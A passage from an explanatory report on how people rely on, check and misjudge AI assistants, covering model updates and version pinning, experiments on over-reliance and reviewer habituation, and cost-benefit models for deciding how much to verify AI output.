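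The right weight depends on how far updates tend to move the success rate. Let p be the old success rate, n the number of old results and τ the typical size of the shift. The old record leaves a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n, and the update adds τ². Setting the total equal to the variance from a smaller record of wn results gives:

w = 1 ÷ (1 + nτ² ÷ (p(1 − p)))

With 100 results and a 95% success rate, a weight of 0.2 suits someone who expects a typical shift of about 4.4 percentage points. The formula also limits how much the old record can count. However large n is, wn stays below p(1 − p) ÷ τ², which is 25 here, so ten thousand old claims would count for less than 25 new ones.

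Discounting the overall record doesn't show where errors have moved. In the earlier example, the old version got 80 of 100 claims right, so giving that record a weight of 0.2 produces an estimate of 77%. That is too low for the new version, which gets 90% right, and it doesn't reveal that 7 of the 80 claims the officer had stopped checking are now wrong. Keeping separate records for different kinds of claim, and checking a few of each kind after an update, is safer. The checks should include the kinds that the old version always got right.

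### When the assistant starts doing something new

The discount suits a changed model doing the same job, but not a model taking a new kind of action. To pay a claim, the assistant has to make the right decision and then send the right amount to the right account, only once. Its record of sorting claims provides evidence about the decision but almost none about the payment.

If the decision is right 91% of the time and the assistant carries out a share q of those payments correctly, it will handle 0.91 × q of the claims properly. From the old record, the officer can therefore conclude that the assistant will handle at most about 91% of claims properly, but not that it will handle even half of them properly. The officer has no results yet from which to estimate q. Starting from a uniform prior, one correct payment raises the estimate of q from 50% to 67%, and it would take hundreds of correct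 payments to show that the assistant makes them dependably.

An officer might reasonably start with a higher guess for payments if the developer has published results for them, or if the assistant has done something similar, such as filling in bank transfers for approval. The sorting record alone doesn't justify a higher guess. If a release replaces the model and also adds a payment tool, the officer should give less weight to the sorting record and assess payments almost from scratch.

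### Two updates that caught users unprepared

An early documented case involved GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Cacioli cites measurements showing that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Someone who had tested it on primes in March would have had good evidence for trusting it, but that evidence was out of date by June.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in 2025, many users protested under the slogan "#Keep4o". They complained that they had lost useful functions, and some felt they had lost a friend. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,063 Reddit posts about AI and found a backlash around GPT-5, followed by a recovery around its successor, GPT-5.1.

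The effects lasted longer for people who use chatbots as companions. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes the GPT-5 update as a long-term turning point for their communities on Reddit. Reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them made up a third of the discussions it analysed. Reddit posters aren't typical users, and their posts record feelings more than trust in the assistant's accuracy. But the posts show that a compatibility score based on correct answers can miss changes that matter a great deal to users, such as a different manner.

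### Release notes, system cards and pinned versions

Developers have three main ways to tell users about changes or protect them from surprises. Release notes list what is new. System cards report the tests a developer ran on a model, usually with an emphasis on safety. Pinning lets a customer keep using one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers offer.

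| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions for programmers | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation for pinning a version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which version each general model name leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Test results that name the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm they are using the tested version | 0 of 9 |
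| The exact version behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Release notes cover launches and prices well, but only three or four of the nine developers (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how existing models behave. System cards are far more detailed, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to over 200 pages. A finance officer still can't learn from a card whether the model has got worse at foreign expense claims, and can't be sure that the card's results apply without knowing the exact version in use.

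Pinning protects users better, provided they request an exact version. Many programs instead use a general name, which points to whichever version the developer currently recommends. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. It announced these changes, but a company that never read the announcements would have received them anyway.

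A pinned model can also behave differently if the developer changes the instructions, filters or tools around it. Outsiders have to take the developer's word that nothing has changed. Developers could let them check instead. The hosting company Replicate, for example, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so customers can confirm they are still using the same one.

Abraham and Bucknall used only public information, and one person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. Their figures measure what developers disclose, but not how often assistants change without notice. They propose that developers log every change to these surrounding parts, update their documentation when behaviour drifts past a set limit, and repeat their full evaluations when abilities or refusals change substantially. They acknowledge that developers might then optimize for the reference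 tests while behaviour outside those tests drifted.

Even a conscientious developer can't test every use, a point Mohanty and colleagues make about specialist work, where thorough testing is often too expensive. Customers can do some of the testing themselves by keeping past cases with known answers and running them through each new version. If the assistant now gets 7 of the 80 trusted claims wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of the errors 88% of the time. Running each claim about three times would help separate real changes from ordinary variation.

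Freezing a version also means giving up improvements. In the expense example, an officer who stays with the old version has to review 20 claims in every 100. One who switches and learns where the new version fails needs to review only 10, while one who switches and keeps the old habits lets seven errors through. The best course is to keep relying on the old version while running the new one alongside it, and to review the cases where their results differ before switching.

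This is possible only while both versions are available, and pinned versions eventually expire. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service for programmers in April 2026, though Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. People who use an assistant through a chat app often can't choose when to switch versions and may not know they have switched.

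## When and why do people rely too much?

An officer who keeps old habits after an update lets errors through because those habits suited a different assistant. People also accept wrong answers from assistants that haven't changed. Seeing an answer on the screen can make them feel that they know it, a cause researchers have tested in large experiments. Long experience can make people look less closely, and the work can go beyond what they are able to judge, though the evidence for these two causes is suggestive. People may also copy colleagues who don't check, but this is still mostly theory.

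### An available answer displaces doubt

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit that they don't know an answer when they can ask an AI. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

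In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when there was no AI.

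One experiment asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Those without AI gave an average rating of 30 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with AI gave an average rating of 76 and got 10% right.

In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. The table shows the experiment in which every question came with a reminder of these terms.

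| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people consult the AI less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and get more answers right, but it restored little of their doubt. Under the payment rule, a person could decline every question and lose nothing, but people with AI lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions and people without it lost an average of 3 cents.

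Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but that was harder for participants to judge at the time. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, so a participant who expected the AI to know about films had a fair reason to answer. The researchers also tried three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. No one has tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually right and answering would often be the better choice.

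The fall in right answers is stronger evidence that people relied too much on the AI. If the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, those who used it would have got at least as many answers right as those who didn't. Without payment, they got about a third as many, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

Reasoning puzzles produce a similar pattern. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. People could consult an AI that was sometimes faulty. Following it helped when it was accurate and hurt when it was faulty, but using it raised people's confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. Neither time pressure nor payment with feedback removed the pattern. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and found it more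 common among people who trusted AI more or enjoyed thinking less.

Talking to an assistant can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a language model argued for answers it had been told to defend. Students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76% over the course of the final question, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. In a later experiment, people followed the model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time, which suggests that they defer more to AI than to other people.

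### Scrutiny fades with repetition

These experiments last minutes, but people use assistants for months. Software projects keep records that show what happens over that time. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or only comments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. The reviews came from 400 people who had each done at least ten over about seven months of 2025. The researchers ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths.

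| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change. Even in the last tenth, most reviews did not end in approval, so few of these people can have been approving everything.

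Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good and sensibly relaxed their standards. A growing backlog may have delayed reviews and led to more approvals. Or reviewers may have started approving by reflex after many changes caused no trouble.

The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who began approving more often also commented less. They argue that a reviewer who was simply better informed would approve more often while checking just as carefully. But the number of comments is a poor measure of care, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to say. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

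The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A backlog would produce such a rise, but the figure isn't conclusive either, because it includes all the hours when nobody was looking at the code.

In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the same pattern would appear if the agents were improving, and their developers did update them during 2025. The better evidence for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If the agents' code had improved steadily, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers also gain experience as the months pass, so the two effects are hard to separate.

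Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. If the share of agents' changes that deserved approval rose from 28 in 100 to 42 in 100, reviewers who approved 42 could have been right every time. If the share stayed at 28, at least 14 of the 42 approvals were mistakes. The recorded approvals would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to count the bugs later found in approved code, or plant known faults and see whether experienced reviewers missed more of them.

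### Work outruns the user's expertise

Code reviewers can at least read what they approve, but assistants also let people attempt work that they couldn't do alone and may not be able to judge. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a statistical model that predicted which employees would leave, a task the company had used when hiring data scientists. They thought aloud while working with a coding agent.

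The task's data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants needed a substitute measure of departures. Without guidance, the agent built one from the same information it then used to make its predictions. For instance, it might count everyone who sent few emails as having left, then "predict" departures from the number of emails sent. Such a model scores about 90% or more on accuracy but is useless for predicting who will leave.

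Fifteen participants built a working model. Eleven of those models contained the circular reasoning, and none of the 11 people who built them noticed. They included seven of the nine novices and four of the six participants with more data science experience, so the more experienced group did only slightly better.

The researchers also rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who kept more finished less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understood their work better (+0.73). The difference shows in how they went about building the model:

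| | Participants | Task completed | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated the work to the agent | 13 | 68% | 52% |
| Steered the agent themselves | 6 | 27% | 62% |

The remaining participant declined to build anything. Ma and colleagues say that people who delegated more finished more but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for the claim about invalid solutions is weak. With so few participants, a ten-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers tested only one difference in validity, between participants who understood their work well and those who didn't, and it was not statistically significant. The scoring may also favor people who did less, because graders skipped any item that didn't apply, and someone who never trains a model can't make mistakes in training one.

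The loss of understanding is better supported. One designer sent the agent only two messages, one giving the whole task and one asking whether the result included everything required. The designer handed in complete work, but afterwards didn't know that the data lacked a record of who had left and couldn't explain how the model worked. Another participant had agents criticize each other's work, and the agents missed the circular reasoning too.

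Reading the output carefully wasn't enough either. In a separate exercise without AI, participants looked for faults in a finished analysis. About 70% noticed that it wrongly left out people who hadn't adopted the tool it was about, an exclusion the text stated openly. Nobody noticed that it discussed a correlation of −0.005, practically zero, as if it were a real negative relationship. Finding that fault required comparing the text with the numbers.

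Excessive trust explains little of this. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but those results were no better or worse than other people's. The person who trusted it least, a designer with little experience of data science, relied on it anyway: "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." Novices also misjudged how much control they kept. Seven of the 12 reported more involvement than they showed in the session, and none reported less, though they were describing their normal work rather than this task.

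The time limit must account for part of the trade-off. Job applicants had several days. With more time, the careful participants might have finished and the others might have gone back to check. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. They also note that agents increasingly let users waive approval of individual actions, which would give a novice fewer chances to notice a problem.

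### Not checking can spread

A new employee who sees that nobody in the office checks the assistant's work may conclude that there is no need to. Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, used a simulation to work out where this could lead. It has 400 imaginary users who face a series of tasks. For each task, a user can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer. Users who check learn how good the answer really was, while those who don't get a vaguer and rosier impression. Some also see what their contacts do. The value that a user places on accepting an answer unchecked is:

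value = trust in the AI − cost of using it + s × π

Here π is the share of the user's contacts who accepted an answer unchecked in the previous round, weighted by each contact's influence, and s is how strongly that share sways the user. A fully correct answer is worth 1. The chance that a user picks an option is proportional to e^(10 × value), so users usually, but not always, pick the option they value most.

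Suppose s is 0.3 and half of a user's contacts don't check. The value of accepting an answer unchecked then rises by 0.15, which multiplies the odds of choosing that over checking by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Some users then stop checking. This raises π for their contacts, who become more likely to stop too.

With a poor AI and hard tasks, users checked 29% of the time when s was zero and 0.2% of the time when s was 0.6. The simulation's measure of over-reliance, which weights unchecked errors by severity, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. When users only shared their experiences of the AI, their opinions of it became more alike, but over-reliance stayed at about 0.30.

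Biswas then tried to reverse the collapse, starting from a population with an s of 0.3 that checked 4% of the time. Letting users see when others checked raised checking to 100%. Weakening the influence of those who didn't check raised it to 17%, and cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters raised it to 12%. Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. But the comparison is uneven, because the simulation set the influence of seeing others check at 1.0, more than three times the 0.3 it set for seeing others not check. When the influence of seeing others check was set lower, checking recovered only partially.

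The simulation shows that its assumptions are enough to produce a collapse. The most important is that seeing others skip checks makes skipping more attractive, since there is no collapse without it. The simulation can't show whether people in a real office behave this way, or how strongly, because Biswas chose the numbers rather than estimating them from data. To find out, researchers would need to record how often people check an assistant's work and whether this changes with what they see their colleagues do. The simulated AI also never improves or gets worse, so the results don't cover what happens after an update.

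### When is accepting a wrong answer a mistake?

Each of these studies needs a way to decide that a person relied too much. The over-reliance rate depends on which answers were wrong, which people can't know until afterwards. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance. Their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, depends on whether following the AI was the best bet at the time.

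In an example from Biswas, an AI is fully right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers unchecked is the best available policy. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, someone who follows this policy perfectly still has an over-reliance score of 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. Biswas prefers to measure regret, the value a person loses compared with making the best choice. In the simulation, users facing hard tasks had a higher over-reliance score with a poor AI than with a good one (0.28 against 0.12), but lower regret (0.17 against 0.44). The poor AI made more errors, but users lost little by accepting them because they would also have done badly without the AI.

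*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* points out a contradiction in how researchers use the usual definition of over-reliance. Say an assistant recommends paying or refusing each of 100 expense claims and is right about 90. The finance officer accepts 82 of the 90 right recommendations and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, and so makes 17 wrong decisions, eight from rejecting good advice and nine from accepting bad advice. Over-reliance looks like the main problem, but accepting everything would have led to only 10 wrong decisions, so the officer should have relied on the assistant more. The paper proposes looking at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and comparing how often the person follows the AI with how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information.

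A score called "appropriate reliance" can rise simply because people accept more advice without thinking. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The score was the share of cases in which people either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 75%. The score rose from 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. But the added information changed how often people followed the AI without making them any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

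Researchers don't agree on labels either. Raees and Papangelis found three labeling systems in the 22 experiments they reviewed. In the table, "traditional" labels are based only on the advice and the final decision, "appropriateness" labels cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and "dominance" labels depend on whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

| What happened | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
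|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both wrong, and the person keeps the wrong answer | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Person right, AI wrong, and the person switches | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Person wrong, AI right, and the person switches | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

The last row is the oddest because the same good decision counts as appropriate reliance in one system and as a kind of over-reliance in another. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so it is hard to say how often professionals rely too much on AI in their own field.

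Over-reliance is hard to measure well, and some people doubt that it is common or does much harm. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that evidence is scarce partly because the older measures don't suit chat assistants. A user may accept one paragraph of an answer, reject another and ask for a third, which can't be recorded as a single decision to accept or reject. They add that waiting for proof is risky because some of the harms, such as loss of skill, develop slowly. This is a good argument for better measurement, but the lack of good measures isn't evidence that the problem is widespread.

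They also expect errors to become harder to spot as assistants improve, because the wrong answers will be more convincing. That may be true, but there will also be fewer errors, which changes how much checking is sensible. Suppose an assistant makes one wrong payment in 1,000, and an officer checks one payment in 50 at random and catches any error in it. The officer lets through 98% of the errors, which is a very high over-reliance rate but amounts to about one bad payment in every 1,000. Whether the officer should check more depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a wrong payment does.

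We can call such a person complacent only if we know how much checking would have been best. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked this out for people in a flight simulation who monitored one automated task while doing others. Applying the model to data from an earlier experiment showed that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less well by that standard, which gives some support to calling them complacent. The code review study has no such standard, so a fall in comments can't show that reviewers now check too little.

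## How much checking is worth it, and when is it too much?

Whether a finance officer checks too little or too much depends on what a check costs and what it saves. A check pays when:

chance of an error × loss if nobody catches it × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose the expense assistant gets 5% of claims wrong and each error costs the company $200. The officer's check catches 80% of errors and takes $6 worth of the officer's time. A check then saves 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8 on average, so it is worth doing. If an update cuts the error rate to 2%, the same check saves only $3.20 and is no longer worth doing, because the break-even error rate is 3.75%.

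After that update, 100 checks cost $600 and save $320. Checking every claim is now excessive, meaning that it costs more than the errors it can be expected to prevent. An officer may still feel that the work is worthwhile because it continues to catch errors. Larger claims may still be worth checking, since at a 2% error rate a $6 check saves money on average whenever a mistake would cost more than $375.

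*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the rule. In its model, catching an error saves less than the full loss, because somebody has to redo the work and may get it wrong. If redoing a claim costs $20 and the officer gets it right 95% of the time, each catch is worth 0.95 × $200 − $20 = $170. At a 5% error rate, the check is worth $6.80 instead of $8.

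Small differences in skill at checking can also lead to very different behaviour. By the simple rule, a $6 check at a 5% error rate breaks even when it catches 60% of errors, so an officer who catches 61% should check every claim and one who catches 59% should check none. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in their model, where workers choose between doing a task themselves, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks.

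In the model, the worker's interests can also differ from the employer's. If a missed error matters only half as much to the officer as to the company, the check is worth $8 to the company but $4 to the officer. The company would want it done, but the officer will sensibly skip it. People can therefore check too little without being complacent or misjudging the assistant. The model is theoretical, so it can't show how often this happens.

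### How thorough should a check be?

A check can be a quick glance or a full recalculation. Huang and colleagues assume that each extra bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last, because people find the obvious ones first. One formula they suggest for the share of errors caught is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort spent and α is the person's skill at checking.

Suppose the officer's time costs $1 a minute and a six-minute check catches 80% of errors, as before. That makes α about 0.27 per minute, which gives these results:

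| Length of check | Errors caught | Net gain at a 5% error rate | Net gain at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 24% | $1.35 | −$0.06 |
| 4 minutes | 66% | $2.58 | −$1.37 |
| 6 minutes | 80% | $2.00 | −$2.80 |
| 10 minutes | 93% | −$0.68 | −$6.27 |

At a 5% error rate, the six-minute check saves more than it costs, but a four-minute check has a larger net saving. The last four minutes of a ten-minute check cost $4 and save only $1.32. So people can check too thoroughly even when an assistant makes enough mistakes to need checking.

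### Checks that pay by teaching

The simple rule counts only the errors a check prevents, but a check also gives the officer information about the assistant. That information is most useful just after an update.

Suppose that after an update the officer thinks there is an 80% chance that the error rate is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The expected error rate is 3.6%, so a check saves $5.76 on average, slightly less than the $6 it costs. But if the rate is actually 10%, a check saves $16 on average, and an officer who never checks will lose an average of $10 per claim without finding out.

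The officer could check the first 50 claims and keep checking only if at least three errors turn up. The chance of finding that many is 77% if the error rate is 10%, and 5% if it is 2%. On average, the 50 checks cost about $12 more than they save by catching errors. But knowing whether to keep checking is worth about $1,370 over the next 950 claims. That benefit shrinks if another update arrives sooner, since what the officer learned may no longer apply.

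The rule can also overstate the value of checking a good assistant, because the flight simulation data suggest that people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the officer's catch rate fell from 80% to 60% as the assistant's error rate fell from 5% to 2%, a check would be worth $2.40 instead of the $3.20 it would be worth at an 80% catch rate.

### Checking everything or checking a sample

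Checking a random sample costs less than checking everything, but it prevents proportionally fewer errors. With $6 checks that catch 80% of errors, the results for 1,000 claims would be:

| Plan | Cost | Errors caught at a 5% rate | Net gain at 5% | Errors caught at a 2% rate | Net gain at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim | $6,000 | 40 of 50 | $2,000 | 16 of 20 | −$2,800 |
| Check 100 at random | $600 | 4 of 50 | $200 | 1.6 of 20 | −$280 |
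| Check none | $0 | 0 of 50 | $0 | 0 of 20 | $0 |

At a 5% error rate, an officer who relies on the sample lets through 46 of the 50 errors. The sample is more useful for deciding, with little work, whether full checking is worthwhile. Because the officer misses one error in five, they would expect to find errors in 3% of the sample if the true rate were at the break-even point of 3.75%. By the rule of three, 100 checks that find no errors are enough to conclude that the true rate is probably below break-even. This test is strict, since an assistant with a 2% error rate would pass it only about one time in five.

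The sample has to be random for this to work. An officer who picks out suspicious-looking claims will catch more errors per check but will overestimate how often the assistant is wrong.

Combining the two methods often makes sense. In the earlier example, the assistant got 18 of 50 foreign claims wrong and 2 of 50 domestic ones. A check is worth $57.60 on a foreign claim and $6.40 on a domestic one, so the officer should check every foreign claim, but checking the domestic ones is barely worthwhile. If an update nearly eliminates domestic errors, the officer can switch to checking a sample of those claims to notice if the errors return.

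### When to check a long task

When an agent works through many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose a task has ten one-minute steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and a one-minute check always reveals whether the work since the last check is right. If it isn't, the agent repeats that whole stretch. The expected times are:

| When the user checks | 5% chance of error per step | 1% chance of error per step |
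|---|---|---|
| After every step | 21.1 minutes | 20.2 minutes |
| After every five steps | 15.5 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| Only at the end | 18.4 minutes | 12.2 minutes |

Checking halfway and at the end is fastest for the less dependable agent, while a single check at the end is slightly faster for the more dependable one.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a fuller model of this trade-off. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, participants usually read the agent's history from the beginning to find the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo the later steps. Most disliked being able to check only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

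The researchers used these observations to calculate when to ask for a check, then tested the schedule on 48 people. Compared with checking only at the end, it cut the average time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Agents at the time made frequent mistakes, so the best schedule for a current agent may have fewer checks.

### What checking costs people

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) found that the most common concern was unreliability, which includes the burden of checking. In December 2025, the company had its Claude model interview 80,508 users and sort their answers into categories. Unreliability was a concern for 26.7% of them, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy. People could raise several concerns, and they averaged 2.3 each. The unreliability category also covers false statements and invented citations, so the figure doesn't show how many people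 mind the checking itself.

Half of the respondents mentioned saving time with AI, while 18% or 19% (Anthropic gives both figures) mentioned losing it, either to checking or because others now expected more of them. One complained of a permanent "fact-check tax". All the respondents had found Claude useful enough to keep using, so the study probably underrepresents people who gave up because of the checking.

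In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing agents' code, although such tests can make each check take much less effort.

Some of the work falls on colleagues. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of the 299 people who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. A company that measures only the time authors save will miss this extra work. Reviewers may also need to discuss AI-written code more. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on code written by people.

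Developers respond to this burden in different ways. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed them twice. On average, they felt AI had reduced the time they spent on every task except reviewing. Some said they had become less cautious since the first survey, while others said checking now took more of their time.

### Developers misjudge how much time AI saves

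*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) has the best measurements of time spent on checking. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each one.

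Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics had predicted a time saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line the AI wrote, and over half said they often had to make major changes. In a subset of screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. That would be about 11 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. Even without those 11 minutes, the task would have taken 108, so checking alone doesn't explain the slowdown. The programmers also spent time writing requests, waiting for answers and trying out code that they later threw away.

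To apply the checking rule, people need to know how long their checks take. Someone who believes that AI is saving time overall has little reason to ask whether checking its output takes longer than doing the job by hand.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR started a second experiment with newer AI tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
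|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first experiment | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them, in the second experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, in the second experiment | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR believes the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore left out many of the cases where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do tasks the slow way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of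 experiment can no longer show by how much.

Surveys are easier to run but may repeat the original mistake. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That would mean taking 67% less time, a much bigger saving than for either group in the second experiment. Part of the difference may be real, because the survey covered different people and newer models and didn't exclude the tasks that AI speeds up most. But METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

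### Why some people check everything and others nothing

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended far more on the person than on the question. If people followed the checking rule, they would check more when an answer seemed likely to be wrong. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

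Eighty-two participants consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. Only 54 checked some answers but not others. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, but they checked more when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but people who opened more web pages were not detectably more accurate, even on the questions it got wrong. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict or mislead, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. By the rule, many of these checks were probably worth little, because the chance of an error was very high but the chance of catching it seems to have been low.

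People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers with other AI tools. The evidence that this helps is weak, because each person did no better on the questions where they used more tools. The people who used more tools may already have been better at answering the questions.

The researchers also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and friendly phrases. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer. The effect on right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

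Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. Trust may have reduced checking, but participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found a contradiction.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much they trusted the chatbot and how much they checked its answers. Two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it. Pyae argues that checking is often a routine, like proofreading, which people follow even when they expect the work to be good. One participant reported usually trusting the chatbot's answers but always checking them.

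The two studies may not conflict as much as they seem. Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did, while Pyae asked respondents, mostly students in technical subjects, one question about trust and one about checking. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same response to every question, the correlation became −0.12, which is still compatible with no link. A survey like this can't rule out a modest effect of trust.

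Still, the idea that people check out of routine fits the 82 people who checked everything. If it's right, we shouldn't take frequent checking as a sign of distrust. A routine protects people when an assistant gets worse without their noticing, but it also keeps them checking after the assistant has improved so much that most checks are a waste of time.

### Rejecting good work

Under-reliance is a different problem from excessive checking. Someone who checks a correct answer and accepts it loses only time, while someone who rejects it loses the answer too. Yazan and colleagues use "under-reliance" to describe people with little trust in AI who always check the web and prefer what they find there, but checking alone doesn't meet this report's definition.

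In one study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its wrong answers, but also its right ones. Overall, they were slightly less accurate than people who thought the questions were easier for it. Their doubts made them more sceptical in general, but not good at spotting its errors.

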